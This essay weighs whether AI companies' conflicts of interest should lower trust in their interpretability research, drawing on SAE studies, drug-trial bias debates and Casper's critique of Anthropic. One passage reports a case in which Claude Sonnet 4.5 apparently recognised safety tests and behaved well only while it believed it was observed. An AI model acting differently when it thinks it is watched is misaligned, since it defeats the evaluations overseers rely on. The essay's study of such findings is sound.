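# Whether conflicts of interest should discount AI developers' published interpretability research

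## What AI companies publish about the insides of their models, and what a conflict of interest is

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A large language model, the kind of network behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT systems, turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through many layers and predicts the next piece of text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Anyone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has to examine its internal computations and run experiments on them.

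AI companies publish much of the best-known interpretability research, often about their own models, and they gain or lose depending on the results. The question is whether readers should therefore believe the research less, and if so, how much less.

Interpretability research began outside companies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to neural-network papers of the 1980s and describes later work, in the 2010s, in which researchers inspected single neurons by hand or trained small classifiers to find out what information a layer held. Companies became prominent later, with mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour.

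### One feature, from discovery to test

In the most famous example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They looked for features rather than studying single neurons, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers read as standing for a concept. A direction here is a pattern across many numbers at once, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

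They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. An SAE is a small network that learns to break a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. Training penalises it for rebuilding the original activity badly and for using a lot of feature activity to do so. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

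An SAE produces features without names, so the researchers named them by reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly. For one feature, essentially all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges and monuments also activated it more weakly. The researchers then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand activating passages matched the label, and it rated those with the strongest activation as close matches.

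All of this shows only what tends to accompany the feature. To test whether the feature affects anything, the researchers used steering, which means changing a model's output by adding to or removing from its internal activity. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence than the label alone, because they chose the label before steering and steered in conversations where the feature was normally inactive.

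Feature labels can still mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that were both active on the word "green" and whose most strongly activating texts were nearly identical. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature concerned the numerical codes programmers use for green, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code. The team also collected ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. Claude did barely better than chance when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. The researchers had picked these groups because they were confusing, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary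 labels fail.

The two green features differed in their connections. The one that mattered fed a later feature that pushes the model towards saying "green". Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of connected features that is said to carry out a particular computation, and many of the more ambitious company papers are about circuits.

### Who publishes, and in what form

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which carries long papers, "preliminary notes", opinion essays and frequent short bulletins. In the June 2026 bulletin, *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on whole conversational turns instead of single tokens. A judge model preferred its features as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But those features identified the right turn from a set of ten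 only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE. The researchers ask readers at the start to treat the bulletin's contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Citing the 77% as an established finding therefore gives it more weight than they asked for.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The team set aside the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress towards safety. Critics replied in the comments. OpenAI ran a project in 2023 to label neurons automatically. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay labelled a "working hypothesis",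 he argues that the field misread the evidence that made tools like SAEs seem necessary, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, with mechanistic interpretability as one of nine categories.

Universities and non-profits publish in the same field, often with company researchers as co-authors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. It appeared first as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, and later in a journal. Company researchers also present papers at machine-learning conferences. Reviewed and unreviewed work are so mixed that Barez and colleagues colour the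 citations in their map of methods, using orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review.

In-house research, meaning research by employees of the company whose models or methods it concerns, often leaves outsiders with less to examine. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off certain plots, citing both safety and competition. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) released more with *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained a tool that translates Claude's internal activity into sentences, then published code and trained versions of the tool for several open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Outsiders can therefore try the method, but they cannot repeat the findings about Claude without access to its internals.

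The same tool helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and this kind of use is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding networks and towards present-day safety work, including investigating why Claude misbehaved in particular incidents and explaining the causes to the public. Employees who do this are producing evidence about their employer's product.

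### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine has faced a similar problem with research that drug and device companies pay for. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or conduct where a primary interest is at stake. For a researcher, the primary interest is valid research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to colleagues, and most are legitimate within limits. The committee said that policies reasonably focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but it did not claim that money corrupts more than other secondary interests.

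Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. An employee who owns company shares has one even when reporting an experiment on the company's model with perfect accuracy. The committee said explicitly that the term describes a person's situation, not their character. It added that a secondary interest can affect people without their knowing it, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that it had no effect.

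Academics also want their theories to succeed, but it is less clear whether to call that a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* starts from the same definition but treats training, a research career and curiosity about a topic as part of a scientist's role. The Institute of Medicine, however, lists recognition and advancement among secondary interests. By that wording, a professor known for a method has a secondary interest in the results when someone tests it, and so does a critic known for attacking it. Whichever usage one prefers, the same test must apply to company employees, professors and critics.

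Conflicts also vary in severity, which in the committee's scheme depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, the relationship gets longer and closer, and the researcher has more latitude. The committee noted that standard methods leave less room for influence. Interpretability researchers, in universities and companies alike, have a great deal of latitude because they choose which layer to study, which features to show and how hard to steer. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for judging the quality of an SAE.

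A conflict of interest is easily confused with bias, fraud and error. Bias is a systematic tilt in the results, and a conflict is only one possible cause. Fraud is deliberate deception. Errors are mistakes, and people with nothing to gain make them too. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE could rebuild a model's activity. It later said publicly that it had learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful. Nothing in its account requires a commercial motive to explain the poor choice of measure.

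Readers discount a report when they let it change their belief less than the same report from a disinterested source would, and dismiss it when they don't let it change their belief at all. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a disinterested laboratory's report would raise that to 80%. If the report came from a company instead, a reader who discounts it might stop at 70%, while one who dismisses it would stay at 50%. Neither response implies that anyone was dishonest. A reader can discount a scrupulous researcher's work because the employer decides which projects are funded and which results are published, and the researcher may have no say in either.

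### Four kinds of claim

A single paper usually makes several claims that differ in strength, so a discount has to apply to specific claims. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommends going "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. Potts, a Stanford researcher, wrote the piece for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, and was answering people who doubt that interpretability is worth doing. The advice also applies to readers who distrust companies.

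The most basic claims are about what the researchers measured. In the bridge study, these include the grades that Claude 3 Opus gave to about a thousand passages and the words that the model being studied produced under steering. Anyone with the same model and SAE could repeat these measurements.

A claim about mechanism goes further and explains the measurement, for example by saying that a feature represents the bridge and that the model uses it to produce text about the bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much evidence such a claim needs, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activity changes refusals, the researcher may say that this intervention works under the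 conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the finding would hold against new ways of tricking the model. In Joshi and colleagues' view, researchers repeatedly report the weaker kinds of evidence as if they supported the stronger claim. Their examples include work from OpenAI and Anthropic and work written largely outside the companies, so overstatement is not in itself a sign of commercial interest.

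Clear examples may not show how general a finding is. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and three other showcase features for their clear meanings, and say they are not representative. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average, which supports a wider claim. Other results limit that claim. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE.

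Claims about what a finding means for safety require the most inference beyond the data. The bridge study also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but its researchers caution against concluding much from their existence, since a model can represent lying without itself lying. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, describes a later case with higher stakes. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that they interpreted as awareness of testing, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The two rates are measurements, while the interpretation of the direction is a claim about mechanism. It is a further claim, about safety, that 8% is closer to how the model would treat real users. This claim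 depends on the measurements, on the claim about mechanism, and on the test scenarios resembling real use.

There are three competing views on how a company's stake should affect belief in such claims. The first is that readers should judge only the methods and evidence, regardless of who employs the researchers. The second is that readers should discount a company's research on its own models by default, until people without the same interest have confirmed it. The third is that the discount should depend on the kind of claim and how the company's interest could have biased it. Under this view, the discount would be almost nothing for a measurement that outsiders can repeat and large for a safety claim that only the company can check.

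## The view that only the methods should count

In debates over drug trials, doctors and statisticians developed most of the case for judging research only by its methods and evidence.

### Where a claim comes from

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The circumstantial ad hominem is rejecting a person's argument because of their situation, such as their job or shares, without answering the argument. Suppose someone reasons that Anthropic profits when people think its models are understandable, and concludes that the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does not represent the Golden Gate Bridge. That person commits both fallacies. Anthropic would have the same interest whether or not the feature represented the bridge, so the interest cannot show that it doesn't.

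A reader who merely becomes less sure commits neither fallacy, because doubting that a report is good evidence for a claim is different from calling the claim false. The distinction matters because a scientific paper contains testimony as well as argument. Anyone able to follow a mathematical proof can check it, whoever employs its author. With testimony, readers take someone's word that something happened. When Templeton and colleagues report the grades that Claude 3 Opus gave to about a thousand passages, outsiders take their word for the grades and for how they chose the passages. Courts let lawyers ask who is paying a witness because the answer affects how far to rely on the witness's word.

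The point about fallacies therefore applies fully to a paper's reasoning, but to its reported observations only to the extent that readers can check them.

### Counting the same bias twice

A stronger argument comes from a dispute at Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. A systematic review gathers all the trials that reviewers can find on a question, and often pools their results in a meta-analysis. Cochrane's reviewers use a risk-of-bias tool to judge each randomised trial. The 2013 version covered six sources of bias, and reviewers could add others. They asked, for example, whether chance alone had decided who received which treatment, whether patients and assessors knew who had received what, and whether the researchers had reported only some of the outcomes they measured. For each source, the reviewer described what happened in the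 trial and rated the risk as low, unclear or high.

Funding was not one of the six. According to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, Cochrane's 2008 handbook let reviewers treat sponsorship as an optional extra source of bias, and the 2011 edition told them not to. At a Cochrane meeting in September 2013, the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued for continuing to leave funding out. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) agreed that conflicts of interest were "a huge problem" in medical research, but he saw little evidence that company-funded trials had worse methods or more fraud. He thought the main problems were that companies left out some outcomes, withheld whole studies and picked a convenient comparator, the treatment against which a trial measures the new drug.

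One of Sterne's examples was the influenza drug Tamiflu. He thought it made little sense to rate the published trials as biased, because the bias lay in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly lacked the negative studies. He wanted reviewers to search for missing results in trial registries, protocols and regulators' files. He also wanted them to compare all the available treatments, not only the pair a company had chosen to test.

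On this view, correcting a study's result for flawed methods and then discounting it for its funding can count the same bias twice. Under Cochrane's handbook chapter on the tool, which Sterne co-edited, reviewers should not enter the same source of bias under two headings, and should assess the specific methods that a funder's vested interest may have influenced. Suppose a company reports that its drug helps 20 more patients in every hundred than an older drug. A reader works out that 8 of those 20 come from giving the older drug at too low a dose, and corrects the figure to 12. If the company's influence worked only through the dose, lowering the figure again because the company funded the trial would remove part of a real effect.

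The argument holds only if the reader has found every route by which the funder could have affected the result. *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews* had already given two answers to the worry about double counting. Reviewers do not add the tool's ratings into a single score, so they do not subtract for the same problem twice. A funding item might also pick up influences that the other items miss. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* records that Lisa Bero, who argued the other side of the 2013 debate, also held that the tool's existing criteria could not capture the bias associated with funding.

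Cochrane's handbook contains an example of such a gap. It tells reviewers not to use the tool to assess an unfairly low dose of the comparator drug, because the trial still measures the chosen comparison accurately. Reviewers are supposed to address the dose elsewhere in the review. A trial can therefore be rated low risk on every item even when its good result is due to the sponsor's choice of comparator.

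In *Industry Funding by Itself Is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) side with Sterne. They cite surveys in which company-funded trials did about as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding. Those trials still produce favourable results more often, which Lima and colleagues attribute to weak comparators, over-optimistic interpretation and selective publication (releasing results according to what they show). They advise readers to stay sceptical and to rely on a paper's methods and results instead of its discussion. On this account, judging only the methods takes much more than applying a standard checklist.

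The five kinds of bias in Cochrane's revised tool, listed in *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, all concern how researchers ran a trial and reported it, and Cochrane did not add funding to them.

### The reward for careful work

Another objection to discounting is that it penalises good and bad work alike. In *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1993) compared journals' conflict-of-interest policies to US senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign in the 1950s, when people lost their jobs because of their associations. He argued that a study should be judged on its merits, and that labelling its author as conflicted encourages readers to judge the author instead.

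Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), took a similar position in a 2012 editorial called "Believe the Data". He was responding to an experiment in which doctors trusted invented drug trials less when they read that a drug company had funded them. Drazen wrote that a trial's validity should depend on its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and "the fairness of results reporting". He added that readers owe it to patients who took risks in a trial to believe the data and act on them. The physician and ethicist Howard Brody quotes the editorial at length in a critical blog post, *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?* (2012), and replies that respect for patients has nothing to do with whether a reader should be suspicious of a sponsor. Drazen's argument about patients doesn't apply to interpretability research, which has none.

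Indiscriminate suspicion does have drawbacks. *Cochrane review questions value of industry-funded clinical trials*, a 2013 news report in the Canadian Medical Association Journal (CMAJ), warned that when biased trials come to light, well-run company trials fall under suspicion too, and cautious doctors may dismiss sound results. If readers gave a company no credit for careful experiments, it would have less reason to pay for them.

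But a discount can still reward careful work. According to NEJM's summary of the experiment, the doctors still had more confidence in rigorous trials than in weak ones. The reader in the earlier example, who starts at 50% and would move to 80% if a disinterested laboratory reported the result, might move to 70% for a rigorous company study and to 55% for a sloppy one. The reward disappears only if the reader stays at 50% in both cases.

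The objection is more persuasive about openness. Suppose one company publishes its code, data and trained features, and another publishes only a few charts. If readers discount both equally, the first company gains no credibility from its release and may reasonably keep its materials private next time. Readers who want the discount to improve research should therefore reduce it when a company lets outsiders check the work.

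### Academics have interests too

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a lawsuit about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well. The opposing experts were unpaid but had devoted their careers to their research, and the judge considered them more biased.

Defenders of the methods-only view usually argue that professors also want grants, promotion and fame, and become attached to their own theories. If interests justify a discount, they say, everyone's research deserves one, and readers might as well go back to comparing methods.

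Bero and Quinn Grundy open *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* with the tobacco case and offer three rules of thumb for telling an interest from a conflict of interest. First, a person can in principle get rid of a conflict. An investigator can sell shares but cannot undo their scientific training. Second, a conflict pushes results in a consistent direction, while a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute. Third, a conflict can affect research far beyond one person's work, because a sponsor can pay for many studies that suit it. They say Coca-Cola's sponsorship, for example, steered a whole field of obesity research towards physical activity and away from nutrition.

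They also warn against treating scientists' opinions as conflicts. They cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had excluded some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone on these grounds for supporting a product.

Other researchers give non-financial interests more weight. *Understanding "Interests"* (2025) describes growing evidence that these interests cause problems for doctors and researchers, but notes that fewer studies have examined them than have examined financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* (2024) surveys the range of opinion, including a proposal that would bar experts with financial conflicts from official committees but doesn't mention other interests.

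The rule about direction works better for a whole field than for one person. Professors with rival theories lean in different directions, so their errors may partly cancel out. But a professor who invented a method will usually want it to succeed, and a reader can predict that as easily as a company's preference for good news. Readers have a reason for caution when inventors test their own methods, whether in a university or a company.

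A company researcher who invented a method has the same attachment to it and the same wish for recognition as a professor would, and also has an employer with money at stake. Academics' interests therefore give readers a reason to be more careful with academic research, but no reason to be less careful with company research.

### How much a paper shows

Interpretability research seems to suit the methods-only view better than medicine does. Repeating a large drug trial takes thousands of patients and several years, while repeating a steering experiment takes a computer, the model, the features and the code. With an open-weight model and a released sparse autoencoder (SAE), a sceptic can strengthen the same feature, try new prompts, and see whether the effect survives. After that, the original researchers' employer no longer matters in judging whether the effect is real. Fraser-Taliente and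 colleagues released code and tools that allow such tests.

Readers who have only the paper are in a weaker position because they can judge its methods only if it describes them in enough detail. The view that only the methods should count depends on papers providing that detail.

One of Sterne's examples suggests that papers sometimes contain enough information for readers to judge the results themselves. In 2000 researchers published a trial, sponsored by the drug company Merck, that compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach ulcers but about five times as many heart attacks. The article suggested that Vioxx looked worse because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its cardiovascular risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne concluded that the results had been "staring the scientific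 community in the face". Readers who focused on the data rather than the article's explanation had good reason to worry years before the withdrawal.

Even that article was incomplete. In 2005 the journal's editors disclosed that it had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, which no reader could have discovered from the text. Fair reporting was one of Drazen's own criteria, but Brody objects that readers cannot tell whether a report is fair without seeing the underlying data. In a case related to Tamiflu, he says, finding out what was misleading about a seven-page article could mean reading 8,500 pages.

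NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog, reaches the same conclusion from the number of decisions that go into a trial. A company might choose a weaker comparator, replace the main outcome with one that shows a larger effect, or leave harmful side effects out of the report. The trial would still look rigorous because it would be large, randomised and blinded. Cochrane's handbook cites direct evidence that articles omit relevant facts. In one study of company-initiated trials, more than half of the protocols gave the sponsor ownership of the data, required its approval of the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints.

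Interpretability researchers can make similar omissions. They may not report how many features they looked at before choosing their examples, how many steering strengths they tried, or which projects they abandoned. The choice of comparison matters here too, since a new method will look better beside a weak alternative than beside the best one available. If a company releases its materials, outsiders can draw their own random sample of features, try other steering strengths and add a stronger comparison, but they cannot recover a study that the company never published.

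Outsiders can do much less with closed models. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent awareness of being tested, but outsiders with only the published account cannot repeat the experiment, try neighbouring directions in the model's activations or run the model on different scenarios. They can judge whether the described method is sensible, but they have to trust the company's description to be accurate and complete.

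A defender of the methods-only view can answer that readers should penalise secrecy equally, so a professor who withholds code should lose as much credibility as a company that withholds a model. This standard is fair, and it handles many cases without considering money. But two papers that reveal equally little may not deserve equal belief, because readers have to guess what is missing, and an author's incentives are evidence about that. A missing result is more likely to be bad if a company would lose customers by publishing a bad result than if the authors had nothing to lose.

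Sterne accepted something close to this. He called it "vital contextual information" when most of the evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest. He thought this could be a reason to search particularly hard for unreported results, but not a reason to dismiss the evidence. Reviewers of drug trials can sometimes do such a search, because registries list planned trials and regulators hold detailed reports. Interpretability research has no comparable registry, and a company's abandoned experiments stay on its own servers. Readers who agree with Sterne that a search is necessary will often have to judge the published work without one.

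## The view that company research should be discounted by default

Readers who favour a default discount go further than Sterne. They argue that when nobody can complete the search for missing results, a company's stake should also lower confidence in the published results. They would apply the discount before finding any fault in a paper and lift it only after independent confirmation.

### Bias that the usual checks miss

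Lisa Bero, Sterne's opponent in the 2013 Cochrane debate, wanted reviewers to rate funding as a source of bias in its own right. Bero, Chartres and colleagues (2018), in *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool*, cite evidence from a variety of fields that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product even when their methods carry a similar risk of bias to those of other studies. Bero's main argument is that reviewers' checks must therefore be missing whatever causes the difference in conclusions.

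Bero would treat funding like any other warning sign. Cochrane's reviewers rate a poorly randomised trial as high risk because such trials, taken together, exaggerate how well treatments work. The reviewers don't have to prove that poor randomisation distorted that particular trial. Bero thinks the evidence on funding is of the same kind. She also argued, as *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* records, that sources of bias can overlap, so funding may deserve its own rating even if it works partly through something already on the list. She warned that funding can bias a field in which companies paid for every study, leaving reviewers no independent studies for comparison.

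A practical reason for the discount is that outsiders rarely have the documents to establish whether a sponsor deliberately introduced a bias, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, which concerns reviews of chemical hazards. It recommends that reviewers count sponsorship itself as a risk but keep the study in the body of evidence. *AMSTAR 2*, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, includes a question about whether reviewers reported who funded each study, but reporting the funding doesn't require them to trust the study less.

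The difference that the checks miss could have an innocent cause. A company usually pays for a large trial only after a drug looks promising in early tests, so its trials may succeed more often because it picks better drugs. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who co-wrote the evaluation of Cochrane's tool, thought it unclear whether the link with funding reflected a separate bias, missing studies, some other difference between the trials, or a mixture. But he doubted that the tool dealt adequately with companies that control the planning, conduct and reporting of their trials.

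Bero's evidence also comes from other fields, so applying it to interpretability is an argument by analogy. To make the argument directly, someone would have to compare company and university interpretability papers that test similar claims with similar methods.

### Results that never appear

Readers can apply even a perfect checklist only to what a company releases. Suppose a team tries a useless steering technique on 20 different behaviours, and each time there is a 5% chance that it seems to work by luck. The chance that it seems to work at least once is 64%. If the team publishes only that result, it can describe its methods accurately and release all the paper's code, and a careful reader will still find nothing wrong.

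Medical reviewers who try to judge a study by its methods often cannot reach a conclusion. When Bero and her colleagues assessed 74 studies of diet and drug harms, they needed each study's original plan to tell whether researchers had reported results selectively. Those plans were rarely public, so the reviewers' most frequent entry was "not enough information". Drug trials are better documented, but in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, 89% of 1,242 trials had at least one item that reviewers had marked "unclear".

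University researchers also leave failures unpublished, but if the failed experiment used an open-weight model, a rival can run it and publish the result. Nobody outside Anthropic can run such experiments on Claude's internal activity unless Anthropic grants access. Anthropic's decisions therefore determine nearly everything the public learns about what happens inside Claude.

### Who decides which errors are acceptable

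The philosopher Torsten Wilholt offers a different reason for distrust. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (2015), he imagines giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, about 40,000 of whom carry the virus. The test detects nearly all of these infections but wrongly flags about 240,000 healthy people, so it is right 99.70% of the time. A fake test that always comes back negative would be right 99.95% of the time but would detect no infections. Being right as often as possible therefore can't be the only aim. Researchers also have to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, and they can't determine that from the data.

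Wilholt answers that research communities settle it by convention. Many fields treat a 5% significance level as the highest acceptable. Toxicologists who test a chemical on animals are supposed to give one group a substance known to have an effect, to check that the animals would react. Scientists can use each other's results without renegotiating every such choice because they expect everyone to follow the same standards.

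In *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), Wilholt used this idea to explain what is wrong with biased research if no science is free of values. He defines bias, as Ohnesorge quotes him in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, as "the infringement of an explicit or implicit conventional standard" to make a preferred result more likely. One of his examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded researchers kept testing it on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen, and found no harm. They could have defended the choice by saying that a false alarm would deprive people of useful plastics. On Wilholt's account, that defence fails because other scientists were relying on them to apply the shared standard rather than their own view of which mistake mattered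 more.

This explains why readers can lose trust in a company after a run of individually defensible choices, but not why they should distrust it before anyone has caught it breaking a standard. Wilholt's later work comes closer to explaining that. According to Ohnesorge, Wilholt came to think that standards always leave some choices open, and that scientists must then trust each other to have the right attitude to the work. Interpretability researchers have few settled standards, so readers depend heavily on the researchers' attitude, and a financial stake is a reason to question it.

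Conventions can also be wrong, as Leefmann (2021) argues in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack, on the theory that this would prevent deaths. To win approval, companies had to show only that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. In the account that Leefmann follows, companies and the US Food and Drug Administration together organised the conference that endorsed this substitute measure, and the cardiologist who led its expert panel had company support. Researchers who measured only heartbeats were following the accepted standard, but in a later trial that counted deaths, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

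Interpretability researchers also rely on substitute measures, such as how clearly a feature's label fits the texts that activate it. AI companies publish so much of the best-known work that their practices can easily become the field's standards. A reader who checks only whether a paper follows those standards would miss any bias in the standards themselves.

### When false reassurance costs more

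Supporters of a default discount conclude that readers should start from doubt because wrongly trusting a company's report can do more harm than wrongly doubting it. If a company wrongly reports that its model is safe, people may release or rely on a dangerous system, whereas readers who doubt a true report may lose some time and a useful product.

Even a modest discount can change a decision. Suppose that wrongly trusting a safety claim would be three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. A decision-maker should then act on the claim only when more than 75% sure that it is true. In the earlier example, the reader was 80% sure of the claim after a disinterested laboratory's report but only 70% sure after a company's, so only the laboratory's report would justify acting on it.

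But the 75% threshold comes from the harm that mistakes would do, so it applies to a university's safety claims as well as a company's. The serious harm of false reassurance is a reason to demand more evidence before acting, whoever supplies it, and it makes any discount matter more, but it is not in itself a reason to believe companies less.

### The charge against Anthropic

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the best-known version of this complaint about interpretability. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper listed ten things that the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might contain, with a probability for each. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list.

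Casper was 99% sure that people would inspect the texts that activated features and judge whether they made sense. He gave 95% to experiments that turned hand-picked features up or down, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. The other seven, at between 5% and 25%, would have been more novel:

- adapting a model through its SAE more effectively than with standard fine-tuning methods
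- using the SAE to strip out unwanted abilities that had not shown up in its training data
- finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did contain
- doing the same for one that the data did not contain
- detecting abnormal inputs
- training the model to withstand disturbances to its features
- making edits that the researchers had not chosen to suit the features they found

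Casper judged that the first three happened and the other seven did not. He then scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each item that appeared and subtracting p for each that didn't, where p was the probability he had given that item. A paper that met his expectations on average would score zero. This one scored −0.74, with 0.26 added for the three successes and 1.00 subtracted for the seven absences.

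Casper praised the paper's experiments as brilliant but said the paper had underperformed. Its score of −0.74 is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The paper did everything he had thought more likely than not and nothing else, so −0.74 is the score for the likeliest result on every item. If the seven items he thought unlikely were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of them would happen.

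Casper's criticisms of the research itself are more substantial. He objected that Anthropic kept showing attractive examples instead of testing whether SAEs beat other methods at practical tasks. He thought statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" were overstated, and that the paper ignored earlier work on how interpretations can mislead. He also complained about the publicity and linked it to a policy memo in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz stated that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. He wrote that he was starting to wonder whether Anthropic's approach was better explained by "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible, than by practical safety work.

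One reader pointed out in the comments that the researchers had acknowledged the limits of their work. The paper says they lacked a good way to evaluate their features, and Chris Olah, who led the team, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. On this view, the investment firm was to blame for the false statement in the memo. Casper called these points basically fair but replied that researchers should write defensively when others are likely to misuse their words.

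Another commenter defended Anthropic's choice of experiment, arguing that independent researchers could run some of the tests Casper wanted but could not try SAEs on a large commercial model. Only a company with such a model could find out whether the method would work at that scale. A third asked whether steering didn't already count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would fix a list of changes in advance and compare SAEs with the many other ways of making them.

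Casper is right to ask for comparisons, but a reader who ignored Anthropic's finances could ask for them too. The company's interest matters here only as a possible explanation for the missing comparisons, and there are others. University researchers also like striking demonstrations, and Casper's own list included a training method on which he had published. The wider field did not quickly fill the gap either. Users of Manifold bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten tasks within a year on a model about as capable as Claude Sonnet, and nobody did. Eight is a high bar, but the result suggests that the tasks were hard or that few people were attempting them. Anthropic also later moved towards present-day safety work, as Lindsey described in 2026. This is some evidence that its programme was not meant only for show, though a company worried about its reputation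 might have made the same move.

Other researchers share Casper's distrust. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mostly about studies with human participants. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, said that companies have business incentives to make their models look extremely robust, and found it "very problematic" that people assume the labs must be right because they employ the best scientists. Two academics also raised concerns about the rigour and neutrality of industry research. Two more interviewees, including the only one who worked in industry, worried about commercial influence on the field. A student described a prejudice in the other direction, saying that some people in AI safety think little good research has come from traditional academia.

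These interviews are evidence that some experts already discount company research, but not that they are right to do so. The interviews were not about interpretability, the interviewees were volunteers, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers were under-represented. Academics also have an interest in whether company research is discounted, because they compete with companies for attention and talent.

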